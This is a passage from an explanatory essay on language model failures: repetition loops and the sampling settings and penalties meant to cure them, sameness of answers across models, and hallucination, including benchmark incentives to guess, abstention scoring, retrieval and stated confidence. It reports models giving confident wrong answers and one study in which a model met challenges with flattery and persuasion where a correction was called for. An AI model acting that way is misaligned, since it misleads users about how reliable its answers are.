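Under pure sampling, then, the user sees nine or ten more copies of the line before the answer moves on. With top-p sampling at 0.9, each of the ten tokens reaches the threshold on its own, so the software discards all the alternatives. Each token's probability rises from 0.99 to 1, and the loop runs until the answer reaches its length limit. If one of the ten tokens had a probability of 0.85, at least one alternative would remain at that position and the loop could end there.

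Real loops become harder to escape as they continue, so pure sampling is less of a safeguard than the example suggests. If each token in the loop has a probability of 0.9999, the average rises to about 1,000 more copies before the model escapes, which is more than most answers have room for. After 200 copies, the typical chance of escaping during the next one was 10% for Llama 3.2 3B, but about 0.016% for Qwen3 8B.

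In 71% to 100% of Chen and Wang's test passages, depending on the model, top-p sampling at 0.9 left no way out of the loop at any point in the last ten copies. Pure sampling left a way out in every passage. Chen and Wang inserted the copies themselves, so these percentages measure how hard it is to leave a loop, not how often one begins.

Models wrote freely with the settings their developers recommend. When asked for structured text, such as JSON, tables and lists, Qwen3 4B looped in 21% of its answers and Llama 3.1 8B in 16%. For ordinary prose, the rates were 0% and 7%. The difference may arise because a long list of nearly identical records already resembles the start of a loop.

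Locks mattered less here than the theory might suggest. With top-p sampling, 59 of Qwen3 4B's 360 structured answers looped until the 3,000-token limit, as did 54 of Llama's. Removing top-p sampling while keeping the temperature at 0.6 made locks impossible, but 53 of Qwen's answers and 40 of Llama's still looped to the limit, because the chance of escaping a loop was often too small to help in an answer of limited length. Also raising the temperature to 1 cut these numbers to 24 and zero.

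All of this evidence comes from open models with at most 35 billion parameters, and size clearly affects how often a model loops. On one set of prompts, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 4.5% of its answers and the 4-billion-parameter one in 15.6%. The rates are therefore a poor guide to the much larger models behind the leading assistants, although the arithmetic of locks applies to any model that samples the same way.

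### What the cures damage

Raising the temperature has side effects. At T = 1 without top-p sampling, Llama 3.1 8B no longer looped until it reached the output limit, but the share of its structured answers that contained at least 90% of the requested items fell from 53% to 23%. For Qwen3 4B, the same change raised that share from 15% to 21%. Lowering the temperature makes it easier for a model to get locked in a loop. If the software applies a temperature of 0.7 before top-p sampling at 0.9, a token that continues the loop needs an original probability of only about 0.82 for top-p sampling to exclude every other token.

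A repetition penalty works more directly, by lowering the score of any token that has already appeared. If the penalty has a fixed upper limit, it only raises the probability at which the loop locks. Subtracting 1 from the token's log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), raises that probability from 0.9 to about 0.961, and subtracting 3 raises it to about 0.9945. A loop that keeps getting more probable can still exceed either threshold. A penalty that grows with every copy will eventually break the loop, but it also discourages repetition that belongs in the text.

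Computer code needs a lot of such repetition. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, applied a strong repetition penalty of 1.30 to Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google, and asked it for a Rust program. In 22 of 30 attempts, the output reached the length limit and its syntax broke down. After the model had used the correct command "writeln!", the penalty led it to write a nonexistent command, "writable!", instead of repeating the correct one. The same penalty changed the standard refusal "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus". A milder penalty of 1.15 left the program intact.

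DRY, a penalty popular with people who run models on their own computers, targets copied sequences instead of single tokens and grows exponentially with the length of the copy. To protect formatting, it restarts the length count at every line break, colon, quotation mark and asterisk. A short JSON record contains so many of these marks that the penalty never gets large. In Chen and Wang's tests, DRY left 61% of passages locked when the longest stretch without such a mark was six tokens, but only 0.2% when it was eight.

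To reduce repetition, Chen and Wang propose a penalty based on how often the same continuation has already occurred, regardless of punctuation. The table combines results for 1,800 structured answers from five models with one model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems.

| Settings | Answers with a loop | Loops that reached the length limit | Qwen3 4B accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
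| Recommended | 348 | 319 | 83.0% |
| With DRY | 167 | 150 | 68.8% |
| With DRY and the count | 34 | 0 | 69.4% |
| With the count alone | 92 | 1 | 83.2% |

DRY lowers the mathematics score because a derivation has to reuse its own expressions. In one problem, Qwen3 4B correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) and then gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer. The count alone avoids this loss because it acts only when the last 24 tokens repeat an earlier passage, while DRY penalizes matches of three or more tokens. The count still interferes when the user wants repetition, such as the same chorus after every verse. On tasks that required exact copies, Qwen3 4B succeeded in 126 of 160 attempts with the recommended settings, 76 with the count alone and 29 with DRY.

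People who use a chat app usually can't change any of these settings. They can stop the answer and ask again in a new conversation. It makes sense to leave the repeated lines out of the new conversation, because repetition in the context makes further repetition more likely.

### Loops over facts the model cannot recall

The loops most closely tied to missing information appear in long factual lists. Lazaridis and colleagues asked the four Gemma 4 models (the largest has 31 billion parameters) to list, for example, the 88 constellations or every episode of a television series. The smallest model, E2B, looped in seven of eight attempts to list the constellations. In one attempt, the first 47 entries were mostly correct, and every entry from 48 to 88 was "Volans". The model apparently could not recall any more constellations but still had 41 entries to fill.

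Reasoning does not always reduce looping. When asked to list the episodes of *The Wire*, the 31B model looped in five of eight attempts with reasoning on but never with it off, though the lists it gave without looping may still have been wrong.

Given more room, the two larger models often fell into what Lazaridis and colleagues call doom looping, where a model keeps correcting an uncertain fact without settling it. The 31B model could spend thousands of tokens on one episode title. It once wrote "I am looping. Let me just list the titles correctly" and then kept looping. Because the wording changes with each attempt, software that looks for exact copies can miss these loops.

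Lazaridis and colleagues tried to remove the loops by editing a few neurons in each model. They switched off three of 430,080 neurons in E4B and 1,062 in the 31B model. On new runs, most with reworded versions of the original requests, the number of loops across all four models fell from 46 to 12 out of 384. With longer answers, however, the failures of the two larger models mostly shifted toward endless self-correction. Such an edit can stop a model from writing "Volans" 41 times, but the model still lacks the names of the other constellations. A user can provide them by pasting in a list or using an assistant that searches the web.

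The edits did not reveal a general mechanism for loops either. When Lazaridis and colleagues ranked the neurons that seemed responsible for each of two loops from the same prompt, the two top-100 lists overlapped by only about 10% in E4B and 20% in the 31B model.

*Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) offers a possible reason. The study compared two ways of getting Pythia, a family of older open models, to repeat the same words. In one, the repetition developed after ordinary text. In the other, the prompt already contained the passage twice, giving the model a pattern to copy. When the repetition arose spontaneously, the model's confidence was high from the start, and many attention heads, the components that draw on earlier tokens, each contributed a little. When the model copied the pattern, its confidence started low. A few heads produced most of the repetition, while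 others counteracted it more and more strongly. Two of the heads contributed to both kinds of repetition. If different activity can produce identical text, switching off the neurons behind one loop may not stop another.

Training text also affects repetition. In earlier experiments, GPT-2 models trained on more repetitive text repeated themselves more. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared models trained on the same text. Each started from two random tokens and always chose the most probable next token, looking only at the last two. Pythia 410M ended up repeating a single token forever in 44 of 96 attempts, whereas Mamba 370M, a model of similar size with a different design, did so in one. Training text and size evidently don't fully determine how often a model repeats itself on this test. However, as few as nine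 tokens of prompt can change the result, so the test is of little use for predicting whether a model will repeat itself when answering an actual request.

### Similar answers to open-ended requests

A repetition penalty compares a new token only with the answer in progress, so it can't make two people's answers less alike.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured this kind of similarity with 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations with chatbots. Each of 25 models answered every request 50 times at T = 1. A separate model then converted each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that the similarity of two answers, a and b, could be calculated as

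similarity = (a · b)/(|a| × |b|).

Two identical answers have a similarity score of 1, and answers to two unrelated requests typically score between 0.1 and 0.2. When Jiang and colleagues averaged the scores among a model's 50 answers to one request, the average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models.

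Different models sometimes write the same phrases word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a line of slim iPhone cases with bold designs. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

According to Chen and Wang, a method called *Antislop* (2025) suppresses unwanted strings, such as stock phrases, by going back over what the model has written. But banning "Elevate your" would not necessarily change the idea behind the description, and many of the similarities that Jiang and colleagues found were in the ideas. When the 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the answers appeared to fall into two groups, a larger one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver.

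### The dispute over the baseline

Two people who answer the same question will share a topic, a language and much of their vocabulary, however different their ideas, so it is unfair to compare a similarity of 0.8 with one of 0.1 or 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They used the original answers from 43 of Jiang and colleagues' models and identified the different ideas both by grouping the embeddings and by having Claude Fable 5 read the text.

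| Pairs of answers | Typical similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| To unrelated requests | 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| To the same request, with different ideas (grouped by embedding) | 0.72 | 32% |
| To the same request, with different ideas (labeled from the text) | 0.70 | 20% |

A score above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers contain the same idea. But some effect remains under the stricter comparison. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of same-request pairs scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas.

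The number of models represented among the most similar answers is also hard to interpret. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight of the 25 models. If each model had a style entirely its own, all 50 would come from one model, and if the models were interchangeable, about 22 would be represented. Nobody has worked out what number to expect from 25 different but competent writers.

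Schaeffer and colleagues also collected new metaphors from 15 models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Of the 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% included a river, 18.4% a sculptor, 16.4% a pickpocket and 13.6% a weaver, with some answers offering several comparisons. The metaphors about time did not fall into two groups. Of the original answers from the 43 older models, 90.2% included a river and only 3.3% included weaving.

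This corrects the description in *Artificial Hivemind*, but the metaphors are still much alike. If two people each ask one of the 15 models, chosen at random, for a metaphor about time, the chance that both get a river is about 65% (0.805²). This figure doesn't depend on embeddings or a threshold, so it is better evidence of sameness than most of the similarity scores. Time may be close to the worst case, though, because it was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

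The average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was 0.805 across the 15 models and 12 topics, in line with the original finding. Newer models' answers had apparently not become more varied by this measure.

A comparison with people is missing. "Time is a river" is an ancient metaphor, and many human writers might well choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues paid a small group of people to answer three of the prompts, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and did not use them. Without human answers, we can't tell whether models' answers are less varied than those of the people whose writing they may replace, the concern that gives *Artificial Hivemind* its name.

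### Why models favor the typical answer

Pretraining alone would lead a model to use common metaphors often. Later training appears to narrow the range of its answers further. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which training on human preferences reduced the diversity of a model's output compared with ordinary fine-tuning on examples.

A plausible explanation is that people who rate answers tend to prefer familiar wording. Suppose this preference squares the probability of each continuation and rescales the results. A temperature of 0.5 changes the odds in the same way, as it did for "diligent" in the reference letter. But here the change is part of the model, so it remains when the user sets the temperature to 1.

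Jiang and colleagues point to another possible cause, the reward models that stand in for human raters during training. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with the scores of six reward models. The scores agreed less with the human ratings when people considered the answers about equally good. If a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, training will push a language model toward that answer and make the other rarer. Part of the drop in agreement is probably statistical, because any imperfect scorer will look worse when the answers differ little in quality. The researchers also didn't train a language model on these scores, so the effect on variety is an inference.

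If training narrows the range of answers, better training might widen it again. Schaeffer and colleagues quote *Artificial Hivemind* as calling for "more generalizable solutions" at the training level, and object that the paper tested only one alternative, a sampling method called min-p. They argue that min-p has never been shown to increase diversity, so its failure is not evidence against other methods that work without retraining. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* more cautiously describes training as one part of a broader approach, and the scores for unrelated answers as only a reference for the scale. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much prompting can help.

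### Asking for something different

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" and of the matching prompts for the other 11 topics. One rewording only added the word "creative". Another asked the model to consider what most language models would write and then choose a different approach. The most effective rewording overall told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery who avoided clichés.

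All five made the embeddings more varied. With the poet prompt, one measure of how many independent directions the answers spread in, pooled over all the models, rose from 13.8 to 44.8. That could reflect new ideas or only more colorful wording, so Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label the main idea in each answer and calculated the effective number of ideas:

N = exp(−Σ s ln s),

where s is the share of answers with a given idea. Three equally common ideas give N = 3, while three ideas with shares of 80%, 10% and 10% give about 1.9.

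The effective number of ideas rose modestly, from 3.34 with the plain prompt to 3.99 with the poet prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. Among answers that the labeler could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% with the strongest rewordings. But the share of answers that the labeler could not classify rose from 20% to around 40%, which makes both results uncertain. Schaeffer and colleagues did not assess whether the new metaphors were good.

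Schaeffer and colleagues cite *Verbalized Sampling* (2026) as another example of work that increased measured diversity by changing the prompt. On one benchmark of whether answers were truly distinct, a general instruction to be novel helped only marginally. Overall, asking for originality seems to be an easy way to avoid the most obvious answer, but less dependable for getting many different ones.

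Asking for several options at once may work better. In the time experiment, 132 of the 750 answers listed several metaphors although the prompt had requested only one. Of the 37 different comparisons in the answers, 26 appeared only in these lists. When these lists are excluded, the river's share rises to 85.1% and the effective number of comparisons falls from 6.23 to 1.86. A plausible explanation is that a model writing a list has "river" in its context and can choose something else for the next item, whereas a model answering the same request in a new conversation doesn't have its earlier answer in context. However, five of the 15 models wrote most of the lists, so the comparison partly reflects differences between models.

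None of the five rewordings added facts about the user or the metaphor's purpose, such as that it was for a retiring watchmaker. A model's output does change greatly with the subject of the prompt, since answers to unrelated requests were not very similar. Paraphrasing changes it much less, and Jiang and colleagues found word-for-word overlaps between answers to differently worded versions of the same request. It seems reasonable to expect that new facts would change the output more than new wording, but neither experiment measured the effect of adding a few such facts to an otherwise identical request.

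Asking for startling imagery in a reference letter would be a mistake. A residency committee doesn't mind if two letters have the same structure, provided it can learn from each what that student did. The professor's account of an unusual case on the wards gives the student's letter something no other letter has, even if it still opens by saying that it is a pleasure to recommend her.

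## Confident errors when the information is missing

When ChatGPT was given only Joseph's name, age, sex and university, it invented engineering clubs for him. Such inventions are hallucinations, statements that are false or unsupported by the sources but presented as fact. They also occur when the prompt is clear but the model lacks the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

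Kalai and colleagues, who work mostly at OpenAI, trace such errors to two stages of development. Pretraining produces the errors, and the way developers grade finished models then discourages the models from saying "I don't know" instead.

### Facts that appear only once

Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur constantly in training text, so models learn them well. But nothing else about a person predicts their birthday, so a model that has never read the date can't work it out. It has still read many sentences in which "was born on" comes before a date, so it will tend to write a date anyway.

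Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this should happen with a method from Alan Turing, which uses the share of observations seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species that appear in the log only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next bird will be a species not yet in the log. By the same reasoning, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

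The general result compares writing a true statement with a seemingly easier job, judging whether a given statement is true. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random errors. Any language model can take it, by accepting the statements to which it assigns a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgment rate − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid answers to a question, E is the number of wrong ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the frequencies in its training text. A birthday question has two valid answers (the date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is about 0.005. If a model can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones at all, it misjudges half of the statements, and with δ near zero the formula gives an error rate of about 99%.

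The bound holds even if the training text contains no mistakes and plenty of examples of "I don't know". A model can avoid it only if δ is large, as when the model declines every question, but pretraining pushes δ toward zero. The bound therefore describes pretrained models and does not rule out improvement through later training.

Rare facts don't account for every hallucination. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it reads tokens rather than letters. A reasoning model from the same company spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Models are also notorious for inventing references, even though most books and articles are mentioned several times in print or online. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than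 databases do.

### Why a guess pays

Developers train models to admit ignorance to some extent, but they also choose between models by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks count only right answers. "I don't know" then scores the same as an error, so guessing is the better choice even when the guess has only a 5% chance of being right. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but under its instructions "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer with factual errors.

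The effect shows up in two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini answered more than three-quarters of the questions wrongly. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only correct answers counted and that they should guess, GPT-5-mini went ahead, with 21.8% right against 20.2% for o4-mini, but its error rate rose to 76.7%. By a rough estimate, fewer than one in ten of its extra guesses were right, so when it had declined to answer earlier, it had missed few correct answers and avoided many wrong ones.

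### Charging for errors

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalize errors and to state the penalty in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the examiner wants before the model answers. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

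which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

With t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly lists 2, which the 2026 article corrects.) A model that is 60% confident scores an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so it should abstain. If the penalty were small enough, it should answer at the same confidence.

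| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Expected score for answering at 60% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The first row is ordinary accuracy. The second is the "net score" that Anthropic used in its system card, or published test report, for Claude Opus 4.6. No single row suits every purpose, because inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. The 2026 article therefore proposes stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can take it into account.

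To see how scoring affects a developer's choices, Kalai and colleagues gave four models a simple safeguard. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published accuracies and net scores.

| Model | Right, no safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
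|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

With the safeguard, GPT-5's share of right answers fell by 7 percentage points and its share of wrong answers fell by 30, a trade most users would accept. But the safeguard lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would drop it. When the questions stated the penalty for a wrong answer, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tested.

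Stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough, though. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the safeguard all four scored below zero when it was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by declining every question. With a 3-point penalty, a negative score means that fewer than three-quarters of the answers a model gave were right, even though the instructions made answering worthwhile only above that level.

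The experiment supports the claim that accuracy scores penalize caution, but it involved no model training, so it doesn't show how much hallucination would fall if developers adopted the new scoring. The best hint comes from Dai and colleagues' shopping experiment, in which reinforcement learning made a small model confidently wrong far less often.

### Objections to the incentive account

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that better grading cannot solve the problem. They say a transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, can only continue text. Its probabilities reflect how well a phrase fits the patterns in its training text, not whether a claim is true, and "I don't know" is just another learned phrase. They conclude that only an external check can eliminate hallucination. Their check, called a Licensing Oracle, compares each claim with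 a structured store of facts and blocks those that fail. They report that it stopped every false answer.

Abstention is learned text, but that doesn't mean a model can't learn to produce it at the right moments. GPT-5-mini declined most of the questions it would have got wrong, and the probes that Kamiński and colleagues trained could often detect from a model's activations that a math problem lacked a quantity. Models evidently have some usable signal for when to abstain, even if it is statistical. An external store can confirm an answer only if it contains the relevant fact. For an obscure birthday it would probably have nothing, so the user would get an abstention, which is also what better grading aims for.

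*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) summarizes another argument, a proof that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. In the proof, the truth is defined to contradict successive versions of a model as it trains: the first version's answer to question one, the second version's answer to question two, and so on. Every version is therefore wrong about at least one question, however long training lasts.

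The proof assumes a single correct output for each question, so a model that abstains usually counts as wrong too. It rules out a model that answers everything correctly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the 2025 paper, says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some real questions have no available answer, but that hallucination is not inevitable because a model can abstain. A lookup table that holds a few hundred facts and otherwise returns "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is nearly useless. The practical dispute is about how much usefulness a developer must give up for each error avoided.

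Benchmarks may not be the only reason models guess. Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor who co-founded an AI company, told Axios in May 2026 that developers optimize for speed, user satisfaction and helpfulness, and that optimizing for anything other than truth will erode it. If users prefer an assistant that always has an answer, fixing the benchmarks would remove only one of the pressures to guess.

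Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, and that sorting responses into right, wrong and abstained leaves no place for "I would guess". They also acknowledge that their definition of an error excludes an accurate answer to a question the user didn't mean to ask, such as one about cellphones when the user had landlines in mind. Misreading a question and making unsupported claims can occur separately. In the deep-research experiments by Wen and colleagues, vaguer questions made answers less relevant but no less faithful to their citations.

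### What supplied documents change

Retrieval-augmented generation is meant to give a model the missing facts. Software searches a collection for relevant passages and adds them to the context before the model answers. This improves accuracy overall, but the passages may be on the right topic without containing the answer.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, separated those cases. They call a context sufficient if it contains enough information to support a definite, plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question "Which country does Ali live in?" because there is a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the passage adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. Gemini 1.5 Pro sorted 115 hard examples by this definition with 93% accuracy, so Joren and colleagues used it to label about 1,450 questions from three benchmarks.

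Models abstained less often when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's fell only slightly, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Much of this decline is expected, because the documents made many questions answerable. But when the context was insufficient, models still tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained, especially if the question required combining several facts. Joren and colleagues suspect that any related text raises a model's confidence.

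Blocking every answer for which the context is insufficient would discard many correct ones, because the leading models were right in 35% to 62% of those cases. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, or the passage supplied one missing link and training supplied the other. Guesses on yes-or-no questions can also be right. Joren and colleagues found that it worked better to combine the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence and abstain when the two together predicted an error. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10%. Fine-tuning models on examples that ended in "I don't know" was less successful, and the models still hallucinated more than they abstained.

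Those models date from 2024. The newer Claude Haiku 4.5 still tends to make unsupported claims, but the problem may be easier to control. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, a single sentence telling the model to stay within its reference material stopped these claims. Such an instruction suits a company's help desk, where anything outside the manual is suspect, but is a poor choice for a general assistant, which often gives correct answers that aren't in its documents.

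A model also needs some knowledge to search well. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test announcement by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, gives the example of a question about MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that expands the letters as "Multi Client Persistence" instead of "Model Context Protocol" will look up the wrong thing. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search is inconclusive, a grader that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess.

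### Error rates in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful current test of this behavior because it scores errors and abstentions separately. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that declines every question scores zero.

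When the AA-Omniscience benchmark launched in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Most would have scored higher by not answering at all, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. The current results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a score of 67 and correct answers to 79% of all the questions. The rise is not due to an easier test, because in October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The rise doesn't seem to come from memorized questions either, since 86 models scored almost the same on the public questions as on the private ones.

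The page also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions, so it measures what a model does when it can't answer correctly. The lowest rate is 4%, for two versions of Gemini 4, compared with 17% in an earlier set of results from the time of GPT-5.5. Claude Fable 5.2's figures imply that about 12% of all its responses were wrong, which gives a hallucination rate of about 57%. The table compares Claude Fable 5.2 with a hypothetical model that knows little but often abstains.

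| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (approximate) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% |
| Cautious model (invented) | 25 | 3 | 72 | 4% | 11% |

The gap between 57% and 4% exaggerates the difference in how trustworthy the two models' answers are. An answer from either model has nearly the same risk of being wrong, and the first model answers three times as many questions correctly. A low rate can also come from a model that knows very little. The third-lowest rate on the page, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards.

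The best model now makes far fewer confident errors because it knows more, but when it doesn't know the answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time. The 12% figure is not an estimate for everyday use, because the test deliberately leaves out questions that most models can answer.

AbstentionBench, which researchers at Meta published in 2025, tests models on questions they should not answer directly, including ones with false premises, missing details or no known answer. Across its 20 datasets, training models to reason step by step lowered abstention by an average of 24%. The result predates every model now in wide use, but it suggests that a model can get worse at recognizing problems that have no solution even as it gets better at solving others.

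Questions about the news are closer to ordinary use, because assistants can search for the answer and the facts change daily. In a study that the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters reviewed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. The 20% figure is the closest to a rate of confident error, but people often quote the 45% instead. Developers have since replaced the versions the journalists tested.

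### Whether stated confidence helps the reader

Readers have no benchmark score for a particular answer, but they can ask the assistant how sure it is. For this to help, the rating should be calibrated, meaning that answers rated 90% are right about 90% of the time. It should also differ between right and wrong answers. A rating can have either property without the other, as three invented assistants show. Each gets 70 of 100 answers right.

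| Assistant | 50 of its answers | The other 50 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Rated 70%, 35 right | Rated 70%, 35 right |
| B | Rated 90%, 45 right | Rated 50%, 25 right |
| C | Rated 99%, 45 right | Rated 95%, 25 right |

Assistant A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Assistant B is calibrated and does help. Assistant C is badly overconfident, but someone who has learned to check the answers it gives with 95% confidence could use it almost as well as B.

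A pretrained model's internal probabilities can be well calibrated. GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice answers matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterward. But users of a chat app don't normally see these probabilities, and the confidence an assistant expresses in its reply is generated text that doesn't necessarily reflect them.

John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested the written confidence of three assistants on 60 scenarios from Indian contract law. In early 2026, they asked the consumer version of each assistant for a verdict, the supporting law and a confidence score from 1 to 10. Their main measure is the high-confidence error rate, the share of all cases in which the verdict was wrong and the score was 9 or 10.

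| Assistant | Verdicts right | Average confidence | Wrong verdicts | Wrong at 9 or 10 | High-confidence error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 88.3% | 9.4 | 7 | 4 | 6.7% |
| Perplexity (Sonar) | 76.7% | 8.8 | 14 | 9 | 15.0% |
| Meta AI | 68.3% | 9.1 | 19 | 19 | 31.7% |

The assistants' confidence did not indicate which one to trust. Accuracy differed by 20 percentage points between the best and worst assistants, but average confidence varied little. Meta AI was more confident than Perplexity even though it made more mistakes.

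It was not much better at identifying a single assistant's bad answers. A lawyer who checked only verdicts rated below 9 would have caught three of ChatGPT's seven errors, five of Perplexity's 14 and none of Meta AI's 19. The lawyer would also have had to check any correct verdicts rated below 9.

When a seller breaks a contract, Indian law requires the buyer to give the seller at least 30 days' written notice before hiring someone else to complete the deal and suing for the cost. Asked about a buyer who gave no notice, Perplexity, which searches the web before it answers, described a seven-day notice period that doesn't exist. Meta AI expressed full confidence in an answer that treated another legal question as settled, although India's Supreme Court had recalled the relevant ruling.

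Both cases concern a 2018 amendment that made courts more likely to order a party to carry out a contract. John and colleagues suggest that the many older judgments in the training text outweigh the newer law. If so, missing information may not fully explain the errors, because the model may have been trained on the current rule and still applied the more common one. All three assistants did worst on the ten amendment cases, getting 5–7 right. But their scores also declined across the five groups of cases on older doctrine, from 8–10 right in the first group to 6–8 in the fifth, so ten cases are too few to show that the amendment caused the low scores.

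The prompt probably raised the assistants' confidence as well, because it told each one to act as the equivalent of a Supreme Court justice and give a definitive verdict. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often these assistants would be confidently wrong in response to a neutral question. They do show that a wrong answer can come with a high score, and lawyers who ask for a firm opinion create much the same conditions.

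Challenging an answer is not a reliable way to test it either. Axios describes a Harvard study in which consultants tried to expose mistakes in a model's output, and the model responded with more persuasion, including flattery, instead of a correction.

Repeating the question and comparing the answers, as Sharpton and colleagues suggest, is more informative than asking for a number. In the SimpleQA experiment, requiring two answers to agree removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, with a smaller loss of correct answers. But on 9% to 20% of the questions, the four models gave wrong answers that passed the check.

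## What the user's skill changes

A user who knows the subject can catch a wrong answer even if the model gives it every time. Subject knowledge also affects what the user thinks to mention and which parts of the answer they believe. Stating a request well is a separate skill. Clear instructions make a model's answers more consistent, but special phrasing now adds little.

### How far wording alone moves results

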